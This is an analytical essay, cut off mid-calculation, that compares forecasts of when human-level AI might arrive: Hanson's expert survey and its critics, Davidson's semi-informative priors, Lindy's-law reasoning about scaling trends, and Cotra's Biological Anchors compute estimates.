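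At a constant pace, a field that covered 5% of the distance to human level in 20 years would need 400 years for all of it, so 380 remain. An estimate of 10% leaves 180 years, 20% leaves 80, and 1% leaves 1,980. Hanson concluded that, if the pace did not change, human-level AI was probably a century or more away, and possibly "a great many centuries". In a later book, *The Age of Em*, he estimated that half of the subfields would reach human level in two to four centuries. He expected a broadly capable AI to take longer, since it would probably need most subfields to reach that level.

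Hanson's forecast is the clearest form of the argument from AI's slow record. It uses the speed of progress as its base rate and each subfield's previous twenty years as its reference class. Readers can check the arithmetic, and those who disagree have to identify which number is wrong.

The reports of acceleration deserve more attention than the early summaries gave them. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page by a research group that studies AI forecasts, says only one expert had observed acceleration. That was true when the page first appeared, but its table has since gained three more. Of the nine people who described the pace, four thought it was rising, three thought it was steady and two thought it was falling. Three of the four dated the change to the last few years, so it began around 2011 to 2013. Someone answering in 2012 would hardly have had time to notice it.

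### Why he asked veterans about old fields

Researchers who are asked outright when human-level AI will arrive usually give much earlier dates than these. Hanson thinks the answers about subfields are more reliable, and in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he explained why using construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think about near and distant things. When people think about something distant and abstract, they tend to trust simple theories and neglect messy details. For example, they are confident that they will have a happy marriage, but much less sure how the next week with a particular partner will go. "When will AI match people?" is a distant question, whereas someone asked about progress on problems they have struggled with for twenty years will remember the obstacles that remain.

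Hanson also thinks veterans are better at judging how much a success shows. An outsider who saw AlphaGo beat a champion at Go in 2016 might conclude that AI had nearly matched human abilities. A researcher with long experience could list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than most of what people do. Such experience protects well against the first-step fallacy, but less well against the opposite error, because someone who knows all the obstacles to the current methods may not foresee a new method that avoids them.

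Hanson's other rule was that experts should judge their field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier. In hindsight, it is easy to define areas in which AI has made great progress, and a survey of those areas would be biased. Spam filtering, for example, was hardly a problem in 1992 and became a familiar one partly because the filters worked. The rule is sensible, but it excludes progress in abilities that nobody had treated as a field, such as making a picture from a written description.

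Hanson told AI Impacts that past experience is a guide only while the field's problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar, and deep learning was changing the tools while he was still collecting answers to his survey.

### Why newcomers gave earlier dates

A larger survey used the same method and got a very different result. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the way to human level it had come in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) turned the answers from both surveys into dates. The calculation assumes that each subfield continues at its past average speed, and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

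| Respondents | Number | Median wait from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the field | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, 10 or more years | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |

The figure of 372 years comes from an answer of 5% in 2012, which left 380 years to go. Eight of those years had passed by 2020.

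Hanson suggested sorting the 2016 answers by experience. Experience explains much of the gap but not all of it, because the eight veterans' answers still implied a wait less than half as long as the answers in his own sample did. Eight people is a small group, and the 2016 survey covered only machine learning, so it left out slower subfields such as analogical reasoning.

AI Impacts suggests two reasons why veterans give longer forecasts. Newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, or most of the progress may be recent, so the veterans' average includes many slow early years. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents did say that their subfield was accelerating.

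An invented example shows how much acceleration could matter. Suppose a field's ability doubles every five years and reaches 12.5% of human level in 2016. It stood at about 0.8% in 1996, so a researcher who started then has seen it cover about 12% of the distance that remained. The calculation gives them another 149 years. A colleague who started in 2011 has seen it go from 6.25% to 12.5%, about 7% of the remaining distance in five years, and the calculation gives them 70 years. Both have accurately reported what they saw, but if the doubling continues, the field will reach human level in 15 years, after three more doublings.

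If the acceleration is temporary, though, the veterans' longer average may be the better guide, as AI Impacts points out.

A less flattering explanation is that people give similar percentages whatever period they are asked about. An answer of 12% from a researcher with 20 years in the field implies a wait of about 142 years from 2020, while an answer of 15% from one with five years implies about 24. These are the medians for the two groups. If people say "ten or fifteen per cent" whenever a field has made some progress but has a long way to go, the forecast depends mostly on how long the researcher has worked in it.

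The answers are also inconsistent. A whole field should take at least as long as its typical subfield, but researchers who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied a wait of 32 years, while those who named a narrow subfield implied 44.

The 2016 survey also poses a problem for Hanson's theory about near and distant questions. Besides the question about fractions, it asked directly for the date by which human-level machine intelligence was as likely as not, and both questions gave a median of 2056. If asking about concrete progress made people more realistic, the two dates should have differed, but in this sample the forecasts varied with respondents' experience rather than with the wording of the question.

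### What another 372 years would involve

Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, objected to Hanson's method because a straight-line forecast assumes business as usual. During the twenty years that Hanson's experts looked back on, the compute available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. If a field covered 5% of the distance with that growth, then continuing at the same pace assumes another thousandfold increase every twenty years.

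There are 18.6 periods of twenty years in 372 years, and 1,000 multiplied by itself that many times is about 10^56. Xu and Shulman also did the sum more carefully:

1. World output had grown by about 3.5% a year. Over 372 years that multiplies the money available for the largest training run by about 10^5.
2. The price of a given amount of computing had fallen tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 372 years that multiplies what each dollar buys by about 10^48.
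3. Together these give 10^53 times more compute.
4. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The largest training run in the 2390s would therefore use about 10^76.

The total of 10^76 FLOP leaves out any rise in the share of the economy spent on AI, which would make it larger. It is already far more than the evolution of animal and human intelligence could have involved, and more than ordinary computers could perform with all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth. Xu and Shulman knew that such growth is physically impossible, and this was part of their argument. Because evolution produced human intelligence, a method that implies AI needs vastly more compute than evolution is probably wrong. The same calculation gives about 10^43 FLOP for the 2016 veterans' figure of 142 years, which Xu and Shulman considered more arguable but still extremely high.

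They argue that the error lay in how distance to the goal was measured, and they illustrate it with a savings account. A saver deposits $1 at 10% annual interest and wants $10 billion, which takes about 241 years. Measured in dollars, the saver is 10% of the way there at $1 billion, which takes 217 years. Multiplying by ten gives a forecast of about 2,170 years, which is nine times too long because the remaining $9 billion arrives in only 24 years.

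The saver could instead count tenfold increases. Going from $1 to $10 billion takes ten of them, so the saver is 10% of the way at $10. Reaching $10 takes 24 years, so the forecast for the whole is 240 years, which is about right. This measure of progress is logarithmic, while counting dollars is linear. For something that grows exponentially, only a logarithmic measure gives a good forecast when extended in a straight line.

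It is unclear which measure Hanson's experts had in mind. If "5% of the way" referred to something that grows exponentially, like the dollars, the real wait is much shorter than 380 years. But exponential growth in compute doesn't refute him by itself. If each tenfold increase in compute moves a field forward by the same number of percentage points, steady exponential growth in compute produces steady progress, and dividing 20 years by 5% is the right calculation. To reject that possibility, Xu and Shulman must rely on their claim that the resulting total is absurd.

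They also argue from biology. A human brain has less than ten times as much tissue as a chimpanzee's, and chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the history of life had passed. Yet few researchers would describe an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as nearly at human level. If people rate progress this way, most of the visible gains come from the last few multiplications of the inputs, and their early estimates of the percentage completed will be low even if the inputs grow steadily. Brain size is only a rough stand-in for compute, but the comparison suggests why experts who see little progress might be closer to the goal than they think.

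### Whether compute is what holds AI back

A defender of Hanson could reply that the bottleneck may be ideas rather than compute, and that people might not know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computers. The 10^76 FLOP would then be the compute that happened to be available when someone had the ideas, not the amount required. This reply answers the objection as stated.

The forecast of centuries fits badly with Hanson's own account of how algorithms improve. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* notes that computers had become about a million times cheaper in four decades and that algorithms had improved at a roughly comparable rate. On one production-planning problem, calculation became 43 million times faster over 15 years, a factor of about 1,000 from faster processors and about 43,000 from better algorithms. The similar rates were odd, because hardware came from huge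 chip companies and algorithms from scattered groups of programmers. Hanson thought the most plausible explanation was that good ideas for algorithms are always plentiful, but most are hard to explore on weak computers, so better hardware lets people discover which ones work.

He predicted from this that algorithms suited to hardware that does many calculations in parallel should go on improving faster than those suited to hardware that does one calculation after another, because the first kind of hardware was still improving quickly and the second had slowed. When all hardware slows down, all algorithms should too. If he is right, compute limits the supply of ideas, so the defence that ideas are the real bottleneck still implies that progress depends on compute.

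Chess gives some evidence on how far better algorithms can replace hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that a modern program, Stockfish, would play at Deep Blue's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. Better algorithms had reduced the compute needed about a hundredfold, which saved ten years of waiting for faster hardware. But programmers developed Stockfish on much faster machines than a 1994 computer, so the result is also compatible with Hanson's explanation.

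Hanson has at times measured how far AI has to go by growth in inputs instead of by years. He once estimated that AI needed about three more centuries, or about twenty doublings of the world economy at the usual pace. He expects people to learn to copy human brains into computers first. The economy might then double every month, and if ten doublings remained, they would take ten months. So he accepts that AI would progress faster if its inputs grew faster.

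In the period that Hanson's experts described, compute took about twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In the 2010s, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year for several years, or a thousandfold every three years, and effective compute has continued to grow rapidly since 2020. If each thousandfold increase brings as much progress as the last, three years of growth at the 2010s rate brought as much progress as twenty years had before. Growth that fast could not last for centuries, but once it began, a forecast based on inputs should have become much shorter than 372 years.

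### How the surveyed subfields have fared

The survey is old enough to test. If each subfield had simply continued at the speed its expert reported, these would be the totals by December 2026, measured from the same starting point:

| Subfield | Expert's answer | Total by the end of 2026 at the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | 5% in 2012 | 8 to 9% |
| Language (Cardie) | 20% in 2013 | 33% |
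| Language (Kautz) | 10% in 2016 | 15% |
| Early vision | 5% in 2014 | 8% |
| Robotic grasping | Under 1% in 2014 | Under 2% |

About ten years after the survey began, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, went through its oldest answers. He thought the survey's method was making terrible predictions nearly everywhere.

For **analogical reasoning**, he used a type of puzzle that Melanie Mitchell had studied with her program Copycat, in which the solver sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. He gave OpenAI's model of the time ten of these puzzles at random, and it got nine right. ARC-AGI is a harder set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. According to the blog post *Normalising a Short AGI Horizon*, OpenAI's model o3 had "basically solved" the first version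 by 2025, though not the second. Puzzles are a narrow sample of what people do with analogies, but it is hard to see how a field that had covered only 8 or 9% of the distance could produce these results.

The forecast did worst on language. Christiano already found it difficult to name a language task on which models were worse than people, and noted that researchers had begun to use language mainly to pose other kinds of problems. In 2014 Norvig singled out "deeper question answering" as an area where AI had far to go, which makes it a good test. By 2025 models were beating people with PhDs at difficult scientific questions. This can't believably be described as a third of the way to human level, let alone 15%.

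The answer on **early vision** is harder to score because Timothy Meese, who studies the first stages of human visual processing, may have meant that scientists had come 5% of the way to understanding them. If so, Christiano pointed out, his answer has little to do with AI. If he meant machine vision, Christiano thought that machines were close to human level or past it. In 2026, Clark wrote in *Import AI 480* that computers identifying objects in images had stopped being remarkable a few years earlier. Commercial models now routinely describe simple videos, an ability that impressed Hanson in 2012.

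**Robotic grasping** is the subfield where the pessimists may have been least wrong. Christiano thought it very hard to argue that robots had come less than another 10% of the way in ten years, and guessed that they were roughly at human level in simulation, though he admitted that he couldn't measure it. The same issue of Clark's newsletter reports on new robot hands from Meta. Better hands help, but a robot also needs the skill to pick up an unfamiliar object in a cluttered kitchen. "Under 2%" looks much too low, but there is no comparable evidence that robots now match people at this.

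Christiano could not score knowledge representation because he was unsure what the term covered, and for computer-assisted training he only suspected that progress had been much faster than the survey implied. Letting a critic do the scoring risks bias, and the percentages are too imprecise to settle a close comparison, but for language, at least, the comparison isn't close.

### Where Hanson stands now

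Hanson discounts evidence of this kind. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that every AI boom had impressive demonstrations, and that the people who saw them were just as impressed as people were by AlphaGo. He preferred to track how many American jobs machines were taking over. There are good reasons to distrust tests as a guide to jobs, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls forecasting automation by building ever more complex tests "fundamentally flawed". 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes AI's continuing difficulty in running a business among its evidence, and gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible. But Hanson's survey asked about ability in particular subfields, so slow automation can't show that the answers it collected were right, though it could still support the wider claim that human-level AI is far away.

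In the same interview he explained why he thought AI was unlikely to arrive surprisingly early. If AI could arrive in one sudden leap and the average wait was two centuries, the chance in any year would be about half a per cent, which he thought high enough to justify preparing for it. But most innovation consists of many small steps with an occasional larger one. A project made of many small steps takes roughly as long as expected, and if it is only half finished after many decades, it will almost certainly not be completed in the next five years. He said AlphaGo was a large step, but no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. He still expected human-level AI to take at least a century.

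Hanson (2023) responded to the alarm over ChatGPT in *AI risk, again*, without announcing a sudden change of mind. In a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition to much faster growth "sometime in the next few centuries". After that transition, the economy might double every few months, rather than about every fifteen years as it does now.

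By 2024 Hanson was also talking about a possible pause in innovation lasting several centuries. The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming* lists that pause among the topics of a podcast conversation with him, along with the prospect of full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years and the idea that computing power grows exponentially while automation grows steadily. That idea is close to the assumption behind his survey. In the autumn of 2026 he was writing mostly about how cultures drift, though he also wrote a September post called *Don't Other AIs*.

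Others have become much more confident of rapid progress. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two, because AI is starting to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly every group of forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

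Hanson has lost a shorter-term bet that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. The forecasting site Metaculus resolved its question *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020) against him. A product can earn a billion dollars while far from human level, so the loss has little bearing on his forecast of centuries. It does count against his judgement of how soon AI would become useful, and revenue is much closer than human-level ability to the economic evidence he prefers.

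## Estimating the chance of success from the years without it

Hanson's forecast depends on experts' impressions of how far their fields have come. A forecaster could instead use only the fact that people have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956 and have not yet succeeded. Davidson (2021) worked out what this implies in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only annual updates on how many researchers and how much compute the field had, and whether anyone had built AGI. By AGI he means one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

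### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematics began with a question about the sun. Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. For AI the record consists of failures instead of sunrises. Each year is a trial with the same unknown probability *p* of success, and Laplace's starting assumption is that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The rest follows in four steps:

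1. Think of *p* as a random number between 0 and 1. Each year, draw another random number from the same range, and call the year a success if the draw is below *p*. Every year then succeeds with probability *p*.
2. The first *n* years all fail only if *p* is the smallest of *n* + 1 random numbers. Each number has the same chance of being the smallest, so this happens with probability 1/(*n* + 1).
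3. For the same reason, the first *n* + *k* years all fail with probability 1/(*n* + *k* + 1).
4. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that *k* more years will fail after *n* failures, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1).

The chance of success in the next year is therefore 1/(*n* + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

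The rule gives less reasonable numbers for 1956, when *n* was zero. It puts the chance of AGI at 50% in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is more optimistic than even Simon was. The early figures also depend on the unit of time. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first decade falls to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%.

Counting trials in months rather than years barely changes the forecast from 2020, because it multiplies past and future trials alike. But that forecast is still too high. Someone who starts at 50% has no reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year except that it hasn't arrived so far. In 1956 there was already another reason for doubt, because very ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year.

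### Starting from a lower probability

Davidson keeps Laplace's method and replaces the one half with a lower figure, which he calls the first-trial probability. If this is 1/*F*, then after *n* failed years the chance of success in the next one is 1/(*F* + *n*), and

chance of no success in the next *k* years = (*F* + *n* − 1) / (*F* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Setting *F* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior because it uses some knowledge about how hard such projects are but no details of AI research. He prefers an *F* of about 300. With *F* at 300 and 70 failed years so far, the chance of no success in the next ten is 369/379, which leaves a 2.6% chance of success. The chance of success reaches 50% after 369 years, in 2395. By coincidence, this is close to the 2392 that AI Impacts calculated from Hanson's survey.

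The formula also shows that the effect of the slow record depends on the initial estimate. After 70 failures, an estimate of the next year's chance that began at 1/2 falls to 1/72, while one that began at 1/300 falls only to 1/370. Davidson compares this to arriving in an unfamiliar country and seeing no rain for ten days. A visitor who expected rain every other day learns much more from this than one who expected it every fiftieth day.

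He concludes that the failures up to 2020 make it hard to justify a probability above about 15% for AGI by 2036, but give no reason to go below 5%. Anyone more pessimistic must have thought AGI extremely difficult before the research began, or have other evidence. This is a serious problem for the simplest form of the slow-record argument, because the decades of failure contribute little to such a low estimate.

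Another setting, which matters much less than the choice of *F*, controls how quickly failures change the estimate. Davidson describes it as the number of imaginary successes observed before the start, and the formula above uses one. With half a success, failures count double, and his estimate for 2036 at *F* = 300 falls from 4.2% to 3.6%.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson looked for *F* in four reference classes:

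| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Other high-impact technologies that scientists are trying to build now | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
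| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class he listed 11 great advances in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. He admits a list of successes is a biased sample, and he tries to correct for this in his conservative estimate. The second class contains only two cases, the farming and industrial revolutions. Two events in 10,000 years would suggest a tiny annual probability, but he assumes such events are more likely when technology improves faster, which makes them much more likely now than in ancient times.

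The third class is a check on the method. If applying the same reasoning to every ambitious technology under development implied a transformation every few years, something would be wrong with the method. The figure for mathematics rests on the best data, but he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

From all this Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100. The reviewers suggested other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead cheaply into gold, which could justify a much lower figure. Davidson thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

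### When to start counting, and what to count

The field got its name in 1956, but there are arguments for other start dates. The first digital computer dates from 1945. Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols around 1650, and one could even say that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. In the other direction, computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable only around 2000, so earlier failures may tell us little. The start date changes the chance of AGI by 2036, as estimated at the end of 2020, as follows:

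| Counting from | First-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/300 | First-trial probability 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

The last row gives a year in the Bronze Age the same chance of AGI as a year in the 1990s. Davidson corrects this by weighting each year according to population, economic growth or technological progress. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then counts as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the middle estimate rises back to about 3%.

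The choice of unit makes a bigger difference. A calendar year is a poor measure of effort when effort is growing quickly, so Davidson also counted researchers. The number of researchers in a typical field grows by about 4% a year, so he treated each 4% of growth as one trial. Judging by publications, AI was growing by 11% a year, which makes 2.75 trials a year. That gives 176 failed trials by 2020 and 44 more trials by 2036. With *F* = 300, the formula gives a chance of success of a little over 8%, about twice the figure for calendar years. The extra past failures lower the estimate, but the extra future trials raise it by much more.

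He uses percentage growth because research usually has diminishing returns, and because nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI will take. If each additional researcher-year counted as a trial, rapid growth in the field would put most of the probability in a span of about twenty years.

To define a trial in terms of compute, he had to estimate how much extra compute was equivalent to a given increase in research. An OpenAI analysis had found that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for an image-recognition task 44-fold in seven years. Total researcher-years had roughly doubled over that period, so he estimated that 1% more research was equivalent to about 5% more compute. A trial is then a 20% increase in the compute of the largest training run. This gave about a 10% chance of success by 2036. He raised it to 15% after considering comparisons with the brain and evolution, mostly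 because they suggest a later start date.

| Unit | Low | Central | High | High, counting from around 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

His central estimate gives 30% of the initial weight to each unit and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. This puts the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and at 20% by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%. He chose the weights by intuition, but the table still shows how fast the inputs must grow to make up for a discouraging record. It also shows that counting calendar years assumes that unusually fast growth in researchers and compute makes no difference.

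### Objections to the method

One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post explaining Davidson's work, called the framework useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. It is true that AI research in 1957 was not a single attempt at AGI, but the first-trial probability makes more sense as a statement about waiting times. With one imaginary success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means an even chance of success within the first 299 years, which people can have an opinion about.

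A related complaint is that the chance of success can't be the same every year. AGI may need several breakthroughs in sequence, in which case it was almost impossible in 1957 and became more likely as researchers completed the earlier steps. Davidson tested models of this kind. They gave much lower probabilities for the first years, but after a few decades they agreed with his simple model to within a factor of two. This is because the models include no information about how many steps remain, so the forecaster can't rule out that only one is left. He concedes that he tried only a few such models.

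Hanson was among the academics who reviewed a draft. He begins his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so readers have to search for them.

Another reviewer thought the report was the most serious attempt at the question so far, but wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. A single probability doesn't show how much is known, since heads gets 50% whether a coin is known to be fair or its bias is completely unknown. The report's 8% similarly doesn't show how little confidence anyone should have in it. The reviewer also pointed to events that would change the annual chance, such as a government hostile to AI research or a country attacking a rival that seemed close to success, and expected that ten clever people would think of many more.

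This can affect decisions. In his reply, Davidson imagined that preparing for AGI is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not preparing is worth 1 either way. Suppose AGI is near in one of five equally plausible forecasts and far away in the other four. Averaging them gives preparation a value of 0.6, which is less than 1, so it is better not to prepare. But someone who considers the forecasts separately and wants to limit their worst possible regret should prepare, because they could lose 2 by not preparing and only 1 by preparing.

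The most important limitation is that Davidson's method deliberately excludes all evidence about how good AI is and how fast it is improving. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, since the systems of the day were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 the omission looks more likely to make them too low. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2026, AI went from GPT-3 to systems that win gold medals in mathematics, but six more years without AGI lowered the calendar-year estimate for the following year from 1/364 to 1/370. His forecast for 2036 can't be scored yet, but a forecaster today would need a good reason to ignore so much evidence.

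### The same mathematics turned round

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applied almost the same mathematics to the recent AI boom. He was replying to people who argue that AI will soon level off because every exponential trend eventually flattens into an S-curve. He agreed that AI progress must flatten at some point, but gave examples of forecasters who had announced a plateau far too early. The best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For people who don't understand it, or who distrust those who claim to, he recommended Lindy's law, the rule that we should expect something of unknown lifespan to last about as long again as it already has.

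One derivation assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in a trend's lifespan. If the trend is *t* years old and will last *T* years in total, the fraction *t*/*T* is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least *k* more years if *t*/*T* is no greater than *t*/(*t* + *k*), which has probability *t*/(*t* + *k*). So the trend ends within *k* years with probability *k*/(*t* + *k*), and its median remaining lifespan is *t* years. The mean is infinite because the rule allows a small chance of enormously long lifespans.

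Alexander illustrates the rule with geysers. If a sign says that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, the formula gives an 86% chance of an eruption within the hour. If it says 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

He counts about seven years of scaling in AI, from 2019. The chance that the trend ends within two years is therefore 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, and it has an even chance of continuing until about 2033. As with Davidson's method, the result depends on the start date. He also says AI has been improving dramatically since at least 2017, and starting there lowers the chance of an end within two years to 18%. When he wrote, that chance was more than half if the relevant trend began with the reasoning models OpenAI introduced in September 2024, and under 3% if the trend is progress in AI since 1956.

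The answer also depends on how common long-lived trends are. Alexander assumes that lifespans follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of trends surviving to a given age falls as a power of that age, but admits that he doesn't know what this means for AI. He gets 22% only if the power is one. The chance that the trend ends within two years would be 40% if the power were two, which would make long trends rarer, and 12% if it were one half.

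### Why the two calculations pull in opposite directions

Lindy's law is Davidson's formula with *F* set to 1, so that only a thing's age counts in favour of its survival. A first-trial probability of 1/300 has the same effect as adding 299 years to the time without AGI. Both calculations imply that whatever has lasted will probably continue. Sceptics can use this to expect more years without human-level AI, since there have already been 70, and optimists can use it to expect more rapid improvement, which has lasted seven years.

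The two results are consistent because they concern different events. AI could improve quickly for another decade and still fall short of human level. Lindy's law gives the trend a 41% chance of lasting ten more years, and Davidson's formula gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in that time. Both can be right, however, only if ten more years of the present trend would have at most about a 6% chance of producing AGI, since 2.6% is about 6% of 41%. That is a strong claim about the trend, and neither calculation contains any evidence for it. Counting compute instead of calendar years raises this limit, because ten more years of scaling would then include many more trials.

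In his summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson warns that rules like Laplace's work only when a thing's age is the main reason to expect it to last. For example, someone who sees a month-old building shouldn't expect it to come down next month, because buildings usually stand for many years. The time already passed without AGI isn't the main reason to expect its absence to last either, so he added *F*. His reference classes fit AGI loosely, but he explains how he chose them, and readers who prefer others can change the number and see how the result changes.

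The scaling trend fails the test too, and Alexander makes no similar correction. People know a good deal about what drives it, including what data centres cost and how long they take to build. Companies have already committed money to the next few years of construction, so the trend is less likely to end soon than its age alone suggests. The formula also gives a 9% chance that the trend will last another 70 years, which is hard to believe because the trend depends on exponential growth in spending and electricity. Alexander mainly uses Lindy's law to answer people who predict an imminent plateau without giving a reason, which is fair, but the law is a poor substitute for looking at the budgets.

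The assumption that we are asking at a random moment in the trend's life is also doubtful, because people seldom ask how long a trend will last until it is strong enough to notice. If nobody would have asked about AI scaling in its first three years, the random moment falls in the rest of the trend's life, of which four years have passed. The chance that the trend ends within two years then rises from 22% to 2/(4 + 2), or 33%.

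A comment under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Davidson's summary, extends the idea. If the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them will live within one doubling time of its arrival. A typical person asking about AI timing should therefore expect AGI soon. The same reasoning applied to the scaling trend implies that the plateau is near, so it weakens both status quo forecasts.

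It has an odd consequence, though. If interest doubled every year, a rule of always predicting the end within two years would be right for about three quarters of the people who used it, since most of them would live in the last two years. But if the trend lasted twenty years, the rule would be wrong for the first eighteen. Whether the rule is good depends on whether one counts forecasters or years, and there is no agreement on which to count.

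A real base rate, calculated from many technological trends, would avoid the problem. If someone had found that two ninths of the trends that lasted seven years ended before reaching nine, the figure would hold no matter when people noticed them. Alexander offers no such collection of trends, and his own example of airspeed records shows why it would be difficult to build one. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved and then reached a limit, while the record kept rising because a new technology took over. A researcher could count this as one long trend or several short ones, and would have to make the same choice for AI before using the answer.

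## The Biological Anchors forecast from computing power

A forecaster who thinks compute drives AI progress can forecast compute instead of relying on the record of past results. Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, did this in a 2020 draft usually called Biological Anchors. She estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when someone could afford that much. Her median date for its arrival was 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031 and nearly 80% by 2100.

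Cotra announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), warning that she had focused on the model's structure and that many of its numbers were still changing. The structure has held up well, but one of the numbers was badly wrong.

She focused on compute partly because many methods that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and became competitive only when researchers got faster computers. Xu and Shulman's objection to Hanson relied on the same view, that the pace of AI progress depends on how fast its inputs grow.

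### How much compute human-level AI might need

Nobody knew how much compute transformative AI would take, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. Most of the weight in her forecast went to a comparison with the brain, which *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review by Scott Alexander, lays out in steps:

1. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between its cells. Each passes on a signal roughly once a second, and a signal does perhaps one FLOP of work. That makes 10^15 FLOP per second, although the plausible range runs from 10^13 to 10^17.
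2. Engineers' designs are often less efficient than evolution's, so Cotra assumed that a machine would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per second.
3. A neural network that runs at this speed would have about 10^15 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. GPT-3 had about 10^11.
4. Extrapolating from smaller networks, training one of this size would take about 10^30 FLOP, multiplied by a number that Cotra called the effective horizon length.

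The horizon length is how much experience a system needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A system learning to write books has a short horizon if good books are mostly a matter of good sentences, since it can learn from each sentence, but a very long one if it has to finish a whole book to find out whether it is good. Horizon length is different from a time horizon, which is the length of task that a finished AI can complete. Cotra used three ranges: one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. The middle of the second range on a logarithmic scale is about nine hours, or 30,000 seconds, which gives a requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

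Cotra also tried three other anchors. The first was the computation a brain performs in its first 30 years, 10^24 FLOP. GPT-3 had already used about a tenth of that, and if human-level AI took so little computation, someone would probably have stumbled on it, so she raised the median for this anchor to 10^28 FLOP. For the second, evolution, she multiplied the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by roughly 10^20 animals alive at any time and 10^5 FLOP per second for each animal, which gives 10^41 FLOP. This treats every animal as a nematode, because there are so many nematodes that the others hardly affect the total. The third anchor gives a brain-like system only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and assumes a long horizon.

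### When someone could afford it

The second half of the method projects three trends. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, and Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and that cost to double every two years afterward, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years.

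A simplified calculation for 2045 shows how the parts fit together:

1. The price has halved ten times, so a dollar buys about 10^20 FLOP.
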